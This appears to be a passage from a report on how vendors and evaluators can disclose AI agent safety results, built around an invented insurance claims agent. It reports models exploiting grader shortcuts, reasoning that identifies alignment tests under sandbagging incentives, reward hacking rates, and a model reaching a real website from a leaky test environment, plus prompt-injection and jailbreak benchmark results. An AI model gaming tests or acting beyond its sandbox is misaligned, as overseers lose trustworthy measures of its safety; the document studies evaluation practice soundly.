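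Success on the public tasks is some evidence that the researchers scored the private tasks properly. It is weaker evidence of how hard the private tasks were, because a published study has usually been edited more than a doctor's first request. The researchers could make this clearer by reporting the two scores separately. The same applies to a vendor that tests its agent on both synthetic and real claims, since a combined average would make the unverifiable results look better supported than they are.

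### A package for the claims agent

The claims vendor could combine several of these designs. It would publish its scoring code, the judge's instructions, and its procedure with placeholders for each insurer's payment limits. It would also publish 200 synthetic claims, half of them ordinary and half containing an attempt to mislead the agent, each with the expected outcome, a trace and the grade, so that outside readers could check individual grades. If traces from its own agent would reveal too much about the agent's prompts, the vendor could produce them with a simple agent built on a public model.

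The vendor should also check the test cases. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* admits a task only if an untouched workspace scores at most 0.3 and a reference solution gets full marks. A safety test needs a slightly different check, because an agent that does nothing never makes a wrong payment. A script that pays whoever asks should fail all the hostile cases, a script that never pays should fail the ordinary cases in which a payment is due, and a correct script should pass every case.

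Each insurer would get a copy of the software to run on its own files. With the insurers' consent, approved researchers could examine de-identified traces from real claims, except traces of attacks the vendor cannot yet block. The vendor could also publish a hash of its private test set before running it, so an auditor could later confirm that nobody had swapped the cases.

This package would still not show how often the agent acts unsafely in real work. Suppose the agent fails in 10% of hostile cases and 0.1% of ordinary ones. On the synthetic set, where half the cases are hostile, its failure rate is 5.05%. If only one real claim in 500 is hostile, its failure rate in real use is about 0.12%. An outside reader could confirm the 5.05% but could not work out the real rate without knowing what share of real claims are hostile.

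A stranger also would not learn how often employees catch the agent's mistakes, or whether every insurer runs the configuration that the vendor tested. An insurer that ran the software on its own files would know its own rate, but it could keep that from the claimant.

### What synthetic cases lose

The main objection to such a package is that synthetic claims lack the features that made the deployment worth testing. Real claims include badly scanned letters, claimants who change their account over four months, and policy records that two departments have updated differently. As with planted failures, the vendor can write in only the difficulties it has noticed. *Open Security Benchmark* acknowledges part of this. Its invented companies copy the data structures and common mistakes of real ones, but not the gradual drift of a live system or its security incident records. The paper also says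 that the reasoning its tasks require carries over to real deployments, but it bases this on how the data were modelled, not on a comparison with real companies.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence on how much synthetic material can miss. They compared letting an agent search a library of local know-how with having their software choose guidance from the same library for each stage of the work. They ran the same 24 study plans in four invented hospital databases, twice with each method. In a simple database with clear sources, the agent completed 45 of 48 runs with search and 44 of 48 with chosen guidance. In the three harder databases, which had competing sources, ambiguous dates or 1,024 tables, it completed 87 of 144 runs with search and 137 of 144 with chosen guidance. Testing only the simple database would not have revealed this difference.

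This supports the objection to tidy synthetic cases, but the harder databases were synthetic too, based on difficulties the researchers had met in real work at Mayo Clinic. The researchers also compared the agent's choice of tables with analysts' code from 13 past studies there, and again found an improvement when the agent had procedural guidance. Thirteen cases are few, but a vendor could use a similar check to see whether a result from its synthetic claims also appears in real ones.

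Tests made from real records can lose important features as well. Zhong and colleagues removed missing files, dead links and requests that nobody could interpret, which makes sense in a benchmark of office work. But a claims agent may be most likely to pay the wrong person in those situations, and a safety test can grade them by whether the agent asks a question or refers the claim to an employee. Invented tasks can be closer to real work in this respect than real tasks that have been cleaned up. The tasks in *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* are deliberately vague and often leave out which file to change or how to treat unusual cases, so the agent has to work it out from the material.

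Synthetic cases can also make the grading look more reliable than it is. Wang and colleagues trained a simple text classifier to spot malicious skills. It wrongly flagged 9.4% of benign skills when the training and test skills came from the same mix of sources, but 62.4% when the test skills came from sources it had not seen, where it still caught 95.6% of the malicious ones. The sources differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, and an LLM judge may do better. But a vendor that measures false flags only on its own synthetic sessions could similarly underestimate how often they occur, so its human checks of the judge should include real sessions.

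Comparing experienced staff with novices can help show whether the synthetic claims capture what is difficult about the job. Lu and colleagues gave GAUGE tasks to 55 people and scored them by the same rules as the agents. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. The vendor could ask experienced claims handlers and new recruits to work through its synthetic claims. If the experienced handlers made as many unsafe payments as the recruits, the claims would probably be missing something important.

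The objection is therefore mostly right about rates, because invented claims cannot reproduce the real mix of cases or the difficulties that nobody has noticed. It is a much weaker reason not to publish the claims. If the agent sends a synthetic medical report to the wrong person, the vendor needs to fix that fault, however artificial the rest of the case may be. The vendor can also track what its synthetic claims leave out. If 12 of last quarter's 30 unsafe actions resembled nothing in the public set, the set covered only 60% of the known failures, and the vendor could base its next cases on the other 12.

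## Ways to report a private result without publishing the score

A vendor with good reason to keep its exact rate of unsafe actions private can still tell outsiders something about it. Suppose again that the claims agent acted unsafely in 30 of 2,000 sessions last quarter, or 1.5%. The vendor could report that result in at least six ways.

| Form of report | What the vendor might state |
|---|---|
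| Upper bound | The true rate is below 2.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Threshold | The agent met the 3% limit that we announced in January |
| Maturity level | The agent has reached level 2 of 5 |
| Name removed | "Agent C" acted unsafely in 1.5% of sessions, in a comparison of several vendors |
| Disclosure under contract | The exact rate, sent to the five insurers in confidence |
| Outside evaluator's statement | A testing firm has examined our records and considers the agent safe enough for this work |

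Each of these statements could be true and still leave a reader with the wrong idea.

### How much "no incidents found" can show

An upper bound is the highest true rate that the evidence plausibly allows. It matters most when the vendor has found no failures at all, because "no incidents found" usually sounds stronger than it is. If the true rate of unsafe actions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

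(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty clean sessions rule out only rates above 5%, and the vendor needs 3,000 clean sessions to lower that limit to 0.1%. After 60 clean sessions, an agent could still act unsafely in 5,000 of the next 100,000 claims.

The formula assumes that the vendor would have noticed every failure. If the vendor's method catches only a share s of unsafe sessions, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). For example, 3,000 clean sessions support a limit of 0.2% if the judge catches half of the unsafe sessions, and no limit if it catches none. The safety judges in the international joint testing exercise were mostly more lenient than people, so a vendor shouldn't assume that s is close to 1.

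A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe sessions would flag about 60 in 3,000, so if it flagged none, that would suggest it wasn't working. A report of zero failures is normally believable only if people read the flagged sessions and dismissed them all. The vendor should report how many sessions the reviewers dismissed, since a tired reviewer can dismiss a real failure.

The sessions must also be independent. If the vendor ran 60 invented claims 50 times each, it has 3,000 sessions but only 60 situations. For a new kind of claim, the limit is closer to 5% than to 0.1%.

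A vendor that publishes an upper bound on its agent's failure rate also has to publish the number of sessions, how it counted failures and the share of failures its method catches. Without those details, the same bound can describe very different agents. A vendor that has hardly tested its agent, with no failures in 60 sessions, can truthfully publish "below 5%". So can a vendor that measured a 4% failure rate, with 120 failures in 3,000 sessions, because its upper limit is about 4.7%.

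*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from a security research nonprofit, is a useful example of how to report a zero, although its headline overstates the result. FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models, so the results do not describe deployed agents. It ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model and found no "universal jailbreak" for two of them. By the rule above, at most about 0.3% of random attacks of this kind would succeed against those two models. However, an attack counted as universal only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The headline's claim that the two models "did not fail once" is therefore too strong, because an attack that worked on 70% of those requests would not have counted.

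FAR.AI also says finding such an attack on these models costs more than $14,200, which seems to be what the unsuccessful search cost. The failed search doesn't support a statistical bound that high. If each dollar spent has the same chance of success, the result is compatible with an average cost of about $4,700 (14,200/3).

### A pass against a threshold

Reporting a result as a pass or fail against a threshold commits the vendor to a test it can fail, provided it announces the threshold, the number of sessions and the rule for passing beforehand. Readers then learn from a pass that the result was on the right side of the threshold, but not by how much.

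The vendor can still mislead readers by repeating the test. Suppose it promises a failure rate below 1% and counts 100 sessions without a failure as a pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% passes 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰). If the vendor may try five times and report only a success, the same agent passes about 51% of the time. Requiring 300 clean sessions would reduce that agent's chance of passing on a single attempt to 0.2%, but an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass only 22% of the time. Even the vendor of a good agent has a reason to try again, so the vendor should state in its announcement how many attempts it will make and that it will report them all.

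*FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, compares thresholds set against a fixed baseline with thresholds that depend on the risk already present elsewhere. Fixed baselines are clear and consistent, but they could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. Moving baselines adapt to such changes, but they may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk in which each step looks acceptable. If the claims vendor promised only that no release would be more than 10% worse than the last, its rate could more than double in eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without a failed test.

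FAR.AI's published minimum standard for safeguards is deliberately low. FAR.AI says that a model that fails it can be broken with publicly documented techniques, but that a model that meets it is not necessarily secure. A vendor that publishes only a pass is therefore publishing the less informative result.

### The MLCommons maturity ladder

A single level can summarise several tests. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale of levels for MLCommons, an industry association that runs AI benchmarks. An agent gets a level for a particular task, such as airline booking, and testers move on to the harder questions only after it has passed the easier ones. The right-hand column below applies the ladder to the invented claims agent.

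| Level | Question | For the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, Research Grade | Is there early evidence that an agent may manage the task? | Good results on a public research test of claims handling |
| R1, Capable | Can it do the task in usual circumstances? | It pays a straightforward claim correctly |
| R2, Bounded | Does it stay within its supported tasks? | It declines to book a claimant's holiday |
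| R3, Confidential | Does it protect confidential information? | It doesn't reveal one claimant's diagnosis to another |
| R3, Controlled | Does it act at the user's direction? | It asks before an irreversible payment, and a person can stop it |
| R3, Robust | Does it cope with unusual circumstances? | It handles a file in which two documents disagree |
| R4, Secure | Does it resist attack and misuse? | It refuses a forged change of bank account |
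| R5, Reliable | Is it consistent, predictable and able to explain itself? | It can explain why it rejected a claim |

Each level is meant to support a practical decision. A company could give an agent at Confidential access to privileged records, but would wait for Secure before exposing it to people who may attack it. The working group can also publish a level without publishing the test, since it plans to keep the individual test cases from developers. A developer who knows only that the subject is customer service has to build an agent that can handle all of it. For agents sold as general-purpose, the group may also conceal which areas of work it will test.

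The ladder was still mostly a plan in December 2025. The examples of agents climbing it are fictional, including a car-sales agent that is capable, bounded and controlled but sometimes reveals the dealer's lowest price. The real results cover airline booking, retail orders, telephone support and running a vending machine. McGregor and colleagues found that performance on the first three tasks did not yet justify a test at R1, but that performance on the vending machine task might. No task had moved up, and the decision to move one rests partly on qualitative judgement.

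A level could be misleading for the claims agent. Paying claims is one of its supported tasks, so it could reach R2 and still pay a fraudster. The ladder covers deliberate attacks only at R4, so an agent at R2 may never have been tested with a forged email, and an insurer could easily mistake "not yet tested" for "no problem found". If the vendor publishes a level, it should also list which tests the agent has passed, which it has failed and which nobody has run, and state who awarded the level.

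### Scores without names

The international joint testing exercise published scores but called the two agents Model A and Model B. Seah and colleagues report that about 40% of attempts passed in English. In its best language, Model A passed about 57% of the time and Model B about 35%. The best pass rates were about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested conversation instead of tool use. The tasks and models differed, and the datasets were small, but the comparison suggests that safe behavior is harder for these systems when they use tools than when they only converse.

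Readers could learn this without knowing who made the models, and the organisers were mainly interested in the testing method. But a company choosing a model could not use the results, and outsiders could not rerun the tests on the same system. Stenstrom and colleagues accept the same drawbacks for Provider P's score, the only one in their table that a third party could not reproduce even in principle.

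An author who removes the name must still publish the real number, even if it is bad. The claims vendor cannot publish anonymously on its own, because everyone would know whose agent it was. A trade association could publish the rates of six vendors under the letters A to F, using the same counting rule for all of them. If the worst rate were ten times the best, every insurer would know to ask its own vendor for a figure. But if one vendor has far more sessions than the others, readers will recognise it as the market leader despite the letter. Letting vendors withdraw after seeing their results will also make the industry look safer than it is.

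### Telling customers in confidence

A vendor can disclose the exact rate under contract to the insurers, who have the most use for it and can demand repairs. The contract also commits the vendor more firmly than a brochure would, because a false statement in it can lead to a claim for damages.

The main danger is that the insurer receives a true figure that does not describe its own situation. In the earlier example, the vendor's overall rate was 1.5%, but one insurer's was 6%. Told only the overall rate, that insurer would think its claimants were much safer than they were. The vendor should therefore give each insurer its own rate and the number of sessions behind it. It can also give an upper bound on the other clients' rates, loose enough that no one can work out the rates themselves.

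Claimants learn nothing from this arrangement, and a confidentiality clause could stop an insurer from warning them. It could also stop two insurers from discovering that the vendor told them different things. The contract should at least let an insurer pass the figure to its regulator and to an auditor bound by the same duty of confidence.

### Evaluators who also have clients

A statement by an outside evaluator puts the evaluator's reputation behind the result. How much credibility this adds depends on who the evaluator is and what it was free to report. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) argues that a private evaluator can be biased even when it keeps its test secret and its staff act in good faith. The paper's main example is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models.

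Bansal and Maini argue that a company that sells data to a developer has an incentive to write tests on which that developer does well. They point out that OpenAI and Cohere were customers of Scale AI while it was evaluating their models. They also argue that if the same people write training examples and grade the test, they may prefer models that learned to answer as they do.

Bansal and Maini simulated the second problem with two language models in place of human annotators. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answered 10,000 instructions, and one copy of a Mistral model was trained on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on the same 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 60.9% of the time.

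Bansal and Maini report a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures measure the same difference of 93 votes. Each judge recorded 803 preferences, and Claude gave its own pupil 93 more votes than GPT-4o did, so it gave GPT-4o's pupil 93 fewer. The percentages differ only because the researchers divided 93 by different totals. The judges disagreed by 11.6 percentage points in the predicted direction, which is too much to be chance, but the experiment cannot show which judge was biased. Claude's pupil may have been better, in which case GPT-4o's even split was the unfair judgment.

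The simulation also used no human graders, and Bansal and Maini say they did not see this effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Their case is best read as a warning about incentives. They suggest that evaluators publish their financial interests and that separate organisations handle training and evaluation.

A grader's taste, such as a preference for a certain writing style, matters less when a fixed rule decides the outcome, such as whether money left an account. The choice of tests can still favour a client. Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), a safety benchmark with more than 1,010 hostile prompts, makes 500 of them public and keeps the rest private to prevent contamination. Outsiders can therefore check about half the prompts for signs of favouritism, but the business ties remain.

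Stenstrom and colleagues, whose employer sells business AI, accept most of the criticism. They think a private test should disclose at least three things: worked examples for every type of task, the distribution of task difficulty and grading checks, and a list of all runs. They also concede that excluding their own company's products from the ranking does not remove the conflict of interest. They built the tests around those products and gave none of the ranked companies a chance to reply before publication.

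Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models privately for AI developers, separates its public work from its client work by funding and control. On 1 December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models' results on 17 safety benchmarks. According to its press release, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. The findings from its client work stay private.

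This partly achieves what Bansal and Maini want, but the separation is inside one company. Gray Swan still depends on revenue from developers, some of whom may appear in its rankings. A developer that had paid for private tests might also have made its model more resistant to similar attacks before the public tests. That would be a real improvement in the model, but it could bias the ranking in favour of Gray Swan's clients.

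Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which also makes models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an NVIDIA model did worst on prompt injection, the test of hidden hostile instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. This is some evidence that the partnership did not get NVIDIA a favourable ranking, but it is fairly weak because Gray Swan's announcement lists prompt injection separately from the 12 joint benchmarks.

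A public score still needs a sample size. The tracker's lowest rate of reward hacking (gaming a test without completing the task) was 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios could cheat in up to 11% of similar ones.

For the claims vendor, an evaluator's statement should name the configuration tested, the dates, who paid, any other business between the two companies, and whether the vendor could have blocked publication. A vendor that hires three firms and publishes only the most favorable report is in effect repeating a test until it passes.

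### What a hash can prove

A vendor can make some of these promises checkable with a cryptographic commitment, by publishing a file's hash before the test. The file can contain the test cases, the counting rule and the threshold, so an auditor can later confirm that the vendor changed none of them.

IB2 uses this technique. Its manifest lists the size and SHA-256 hash of every task, expected answer and piece of grading software. Each run also has a plan, whose hash covers the manifest, the requests, the system's settings and the harness. The evaluator may add new results to an existing run only if the plan's hash is unchanged. Otherwise, the evaluator must start a new run, even if the change seems trivial.

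The hash does not prove when the file was created. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent receipt showing when they fixed their sampling settings. The records show only that they had done so by 05:50 UTC on 23 July 2026, when the first complete run began. A vendor can avoid this gap by depositing its hash with an outside party that records the date.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the test is good, because a wrong expected answer still produces a valid digest. IB2's expected answers have not yet had the independent two-person review that the researchers require for the final version.

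Hashes also cannot reveal a run that the company never mentions. IB2 lists 17 runs, of which the researchers published 11, replaced four and stopped two before completion. Each published replacement scored 5 to 48 points higher than the run it replaced. The stated reasons for replacement include an unstable connection and limits on images and output, which would lower a score. But the same pattern would appear if somebody had rerun systems because their results were disappointing. The 11 published hashes alone would not have shown that any runs were replaced. The list lets readers question the replacements, but they still have to trust that it is complete.

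The claims vendor could reduce that problem by numbering its commitments and registering each run with an outside party before starting it, so that a missing result would be visible. If the vendor also commits to a score it will reveal later, it needs the secret random string mentioned earlier, because a percentage is easy to guess.

### Records that can be reopened

All six forms of reporting depend on the test environment having worked as the vendor believed. An October 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, discusses cases where it did not. In one, the evaluation company Irregular was testing an OpenAI model in an environment that was supposed to be isolated but could reach the internet. The name of an invented target matched a real domain, and the model attacked the real site. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity runs and found three cases in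 which models had reached real systems.

Less dramatic faults are common. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, the two models ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Seah and colleagues note that the tasks were still solvable but the faults may have lowered the scores.

SC Media's commentary proposes that a testing contract should give the customer three things:

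- A dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the targets, the model and safeguard settings, and a reference to the stored evidence.
- Notice of any serious defect in an environment the customer's tests used, even if the evaluator found it while working for somebody else.
- A retrospective right to have the evaluator check which of the customer's past runs the defect affected.

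The usual contract requires notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The commentary also argues that promising "the environment is isolated" cannot replace the record, because the customer needs the record precisely when that promise is false.

This is one commentator's proposal, and it mainly concerns security tests that escape their boundaries, but it applies just as well to a safety result that outsiders can't inspect. Suppose the claims vendor tells its insurers that an evaluator found no unsafe action in 3,000 test sessions, which puts the rate below 0.1%. Three months later, the evaluator discovers that its imitation mailbox had been discarding messages with attachments, so the forged email never reached the agent in 1,200 of the sessions.

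If the evaluator can identify those sessions, it can exclude them and raise the limit to 3/1,800, or about 0.17%. An agent that had passed a threshold of 0.1% would no longer pass. If the evaluator kept no record of which sessions used the faulty mailbox, it can't tell how many of the 3,000 were real tests, and the vendor should withdraw the claim. An outsider might have noticed the missing emails if the test had been public. The insurers received only the final figure, so they depend on the evaluator to find the fault and tell them.

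To avoid keeping claimants' data indefinitely, the evaluator can delete the traces and keep only the environment version, settings and dates, which contain nothing about claimants. It could then still identify and exclude the affected sessions, but it could not regrade them.

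## What guidance and law ask for, and what developers disclose

Most current guidance on reporting AI evaluations assumes that the evaluator will publish a result, and focuses on the details readers need to interpret it. The exceptions mostly protect test questions and attack techniques. None of the guidance seems to have a rule for the claims vendor, which has measured how often its own agent acts unsafely and wants to keep the rate private. Legal duties may not apply to such a vendor either, and most developers of well-known agents publish no safety results.

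### What the safety institutes recommend

Much of the guidance comes from NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to call itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members come from nine countries and the European Union, and the practices they recommend to evaluators are voluntary.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* deals most directly with disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wrote this post, and ISED is Canada's department for innovation and industry. The post covers models and the systems built on them, so it applies to deployed agents. Its default is to publish as much as possible, and it asks evaluators to report at least:

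- the purpose of the evaluation and the contexts of use it applies to
- what they measured and how
- the model or system they tested, with its settings
- the limits of the results, including statistical uncertainty
- any conflicts of interest

Under the second item, an evaluator who uses an LLM judge should publish the judge's instructions and model version, and say how far people checked its grades. ISED also asks for a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so it may be no worse than a model that answers 87. By the same method, the claims vendor's 30 unsafe actions in 2,000 sessions would give an interval of about 1.1% to 2.1%.

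ISED lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, lessons from attacking a system, and test sets that developers might train on. An evaluator who withholds a dangerous dataset should still explain how it was built and checked, perhaps with synthetic examples. In public reports on attacks, ISED advises evaluators to leave out every feature of the metrics, protocol and test set that could help an attacker. This is nearly the opposite of a method-only release, because the evaluator reports the result and withholds part of the method. ISED does not discuss client records or withholding the score itself.

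ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the system's developers or owners. The claims vendor could, for example, give the public a range and a regulator the exact rate. The insurers would fall between the trusted bodies and the developers or owners, since they run the agent but did not build it. However, ISED proposes these levels to help developers share more without causing harm, so a vendor could hardly use them to justify telling the public nothing.

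The companion post, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), is closer to the claims agent. It covers AI systems, including agents, in their actual setting. It advises evaluators to reproduce the tools, memory and safeguards real users encounter, to score both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and to compare what the agent did with what it claimed to have done. For some failures, the institute recommends zero tolerance, meaning that a single case must lead to a repair and a new test. A payment to a stranger would be an obvious candidate for this rule.

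On confidentiality, the Singapore institute tells evaluators to collect as little proprietary data as they can, anonymise it early and respect the operator's restrictions. This advice covers data handling during a test, and the institute gives no rule for withholding the results. It also regards comparing results as an unsolved problem, because they depend so heavily on the deployment, and says that evaluators need shared reporting standards.

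NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is the network's first joint guidance, but it is less relevant to the vendor. It covers automated tests of models, mostly tests of capability. It excludes tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and measurements of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, although the network thinks many of the practices also suit agents. The vendor's rate of unsafe actions is out of scope both because it comes from testing an agent and because it measures how likely that agent is to act unsafely.

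Some of the joint advice would still improve a method-only release. The advice is that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, which UK AISI had already listed as a point of consensus in the network. If they revise the prompts or grading criteria, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample. NAAIMES recommends private questions and answers to reduce contamination, which is different from keeping a score private.

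UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises another post in the series, in which the French institute INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. These questions are also useful for deciding what to disclose. An insurer that would stop automatic payments at a failure rate above 2%, for example, needs to know whether the agent's rate is above 2%, but may not need the exact figure. UK AISI says the network will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents.

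### OpenAI's exception for confidentiality

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) is for outside evaluators of frontier models. It covers models that act through tools, but not deployments by OpenAI's customers. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are testing what a model can do, comparing systems or testing safeguards, because each purpose calls for a different harness.

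It then lists six details that reports should include, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The table applies that exception to the claims vendor, using the reasons for confidentiality discussed earlier.

| Detail OpenAI asks for | What the claims vendor might need to hide |
|---|---|
| The claim that the evaluation tests | Nothing |
| The content of the tasks | The claim files, but not a description of the types of claim |
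| The tested system, including tools, harness and safeguards | Payment limits and safeguards that an attacker could get around |
| The budget, such as tokens, retries, time and cost | Possibly its costs, for commercial reasons |
| The methods used to draw out the behaviour | The wording of attacks that still work |
| Checks on whether the result is valid | Nothing, unless the examples quote real claims |

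The last item matters because an agent could get a wrong safety score by exploiting a fault in the grader. OpenAI cites a capability test by the evaluation organisation METR in which something similar happened. GPT-5.4 at first seemed able to complete tasks that take people about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

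In another of OpenAI's examples, which is more directly about safety, the evaluation company Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to perform badly on purpose by suggesting that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it had identified the situation as an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. If the claims vendor published only a clean result, readers would not know whether the agent had identified the forged emails as a test.

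The confidentiality exception is reasonable in principle, since outside evaluators may see unreleased models and private safeguards. But OpenAI does not explain whose confidentiality concerns count, or whether a report should mark what it leaves out. OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because evaluators use this guidance to test its models. A report could follow the guidance while omitting most of the listed items, and readers might not notice. Evaluators could largely avoid this by naming each omitted item and giving the reason.

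The exception applies to the details that accompany a result. OpenAI does not discuss withholding the result itself, and it leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or a model's tendency to misbehave. The claims vendor's rate of unsafe actions in ordinary work is probably closer to that unresolved category than to the three OpenAI covers.

### The Scaffold Safety Scorecard, field by field

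Gringras, whose experiments showed how far a harness (also called a scaffold) can change a model's safety scores, proposes a standard scorecard for model cards. The scorecard has three parts but omits an overall score because the experiments gave too little reason to trust one.

The first part is a matrix of safety rates. Each row is a kind of safety, such as truthfulness or resistance to bias, and each column is a configuration in which someone might use the model. Each cell gives the share of test cases that the system handled safely. For the claims agent, the rows could be forged emails and requests for other people's medical records, and each column could be one insurer's approval rules. A vendor that filled in this matrix would be publishing its scores, although scores on synthetic cases need not reveal anything about a client.

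The second part is the "number needed to harm", or NNH, a measure borrowed from medicine. If p_scaffold is the safety rate with a harness and p_direct the rate for the model alone, then

NNH = 1 / |p_scaffold − p_direct|

When the harness makes the model less safe, the number needed to harm (NNH) is the average number of cases that produce one additional unsafe response. The harness that lowered safety by 7.3 percentage points has an NNH of 1/0.073, or about 14. The 95% interval for that drop was 6.4 to 8.1 points, so the NNH could be from about 12 to 16. NNH estimates are much less precise for small effects. Another harness lowered safety by 0.8 points, which gives an NNH of 125, but the interval of 0.2 to 1.2 points means the NNH could be from 83 to 500.

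The formula takes the absolute difference, so an improvement of 7.3 points would also give 14. Readers therefore need to know whether results improved or worsened. They also need to know which test was used, because one extra failure in 14 benchmark questions does not mean one extra failure in 14 customer requests.

For the claims agent, the previous version of the harness would be a more useful baseline than the model alone, which cannot pay anybody. Suppose a new harness raises the rate of unsafe actions from 1.5% to 2%. The number needed to harm (NNH) is then 1/0.005, or 200 sessions for each additional unsafe action. A rise from 0.1% to 0.6% would also give 200, so the vendor could publish this number while keeping both rates private. Clients would learn that the new version was worse, but not whether either version was acceptable.

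The third part is a methodology stamp, which records whether the evaluators took four precautions:

- They registered their plan in advance.
- They kept graders from knowing which configuration produced an answer. A statistic called Bang's Blinding Index measures how well this worked.
- They had a second grader check the grades, with agreement measured by Cohen's κ.
- They ran a specification curve analysis, which repeats the calculation under other reasonable choices, such as leaving out unreadable answers instead of counting them as unsafe.

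Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In one of Gringras's checks, two judges gave the same label 94.7% of the time. Chance would have produced about 63% agreement, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.86. This correction is especially important when failures are rare. The judge described earlier, which never flags anything, matches human labels on 99% of sessions but has a κ of zero.

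Both judges in that check were language models. If a second language model is enough to earn this part of the stamp, a vendor could earn it without any human grades. The stamp also shows only that evaluators took a precaution, which is weaker evidence than its outcome. A vendor should therefore publish κ itself and state who or what the graders were.

A vendor could publish the stamp and keep the score private, because the stamp doesn't identify a client or reveal how often the agent fails. But the scorecard has no field for the mix of real requests or for failures in actual use, and no rule for withheld results. It is so far the proposal of one researcher, Gringras, who has demonstrated it on six models and hopes that researchers, laboratories and safety institutes will adopt it.

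### Whom the law binds

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more formal than the guidance above. According to NAAIMES, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test itself supports the conclusion), external validity (the result holds under real conditions) and reproducibility (someone can repeat the test and get a similar result). A provider could meet these standards for evaluation quality by letting a reviewer repeat the test in private.

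The code is voluntary and is meant for companies that provide general-purpose models. The claims vendor builds its agent on another company's model, so it may not be covered by the code or by two state AI measures, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315. In that case, none of the three would require the company with the best evidence about unsafe payments to report that evidence, whatever the model's developer had to disclose.

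The EU's AI Act instead regulates systems by their use. Gringras quotes its requirement that high-risk systems achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity". If this applied to the claims agent, the vendor would presumably have to test it, but this requirement would not oblige the vendor to publish the score. Gringras adds that neither the Act nor NIST AI 800-2, the American guidance on automated benchmarks, requires developers to test safety both with and without a harness.

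A vendor should therefore check whether any disclosure law binds companies that deploy agents or only those that develop models, and whether those companies must publish the results or send them to an authority. If the law permits redaction, the vendor should also check on what grounds, and whether companies must mark the gaps and keep the full text. A confidential report to a regulator would give somebody outside the company the exact rate, although claimants would still not see it.

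### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public by 31 December 2025. The researchers chose 30 products from 95 candidates found through searches with language models. All 30 were publicly available, general-purpose and able to take consequential actions with limited supervision, and each was either popular or made by a large or prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or other screen interface, and thirteen were platforms for automating business tasks. The invented claims agent would not have qualified, because it does only one kind of work.

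The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, websites and demonstrations. They ran no safety tests of their own. Seven of them divided the fields by expertise, and at least one other person reviewed each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

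They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine. These figures cover only public information, so a company that ran extensive private tests would look the same as one that ran none. The figure of 25 also doesn't show how many developers had published a method without results, because a single field covered both procedures and results.

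Only four products had a system card about the agent rather than just its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even this count may be too high. One of the paper's case studies describes ChatGPT Agent as one of only two products with such a card, and the published entry for Claude Code refers to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, which is about a model but has a section on the misuse of agents.

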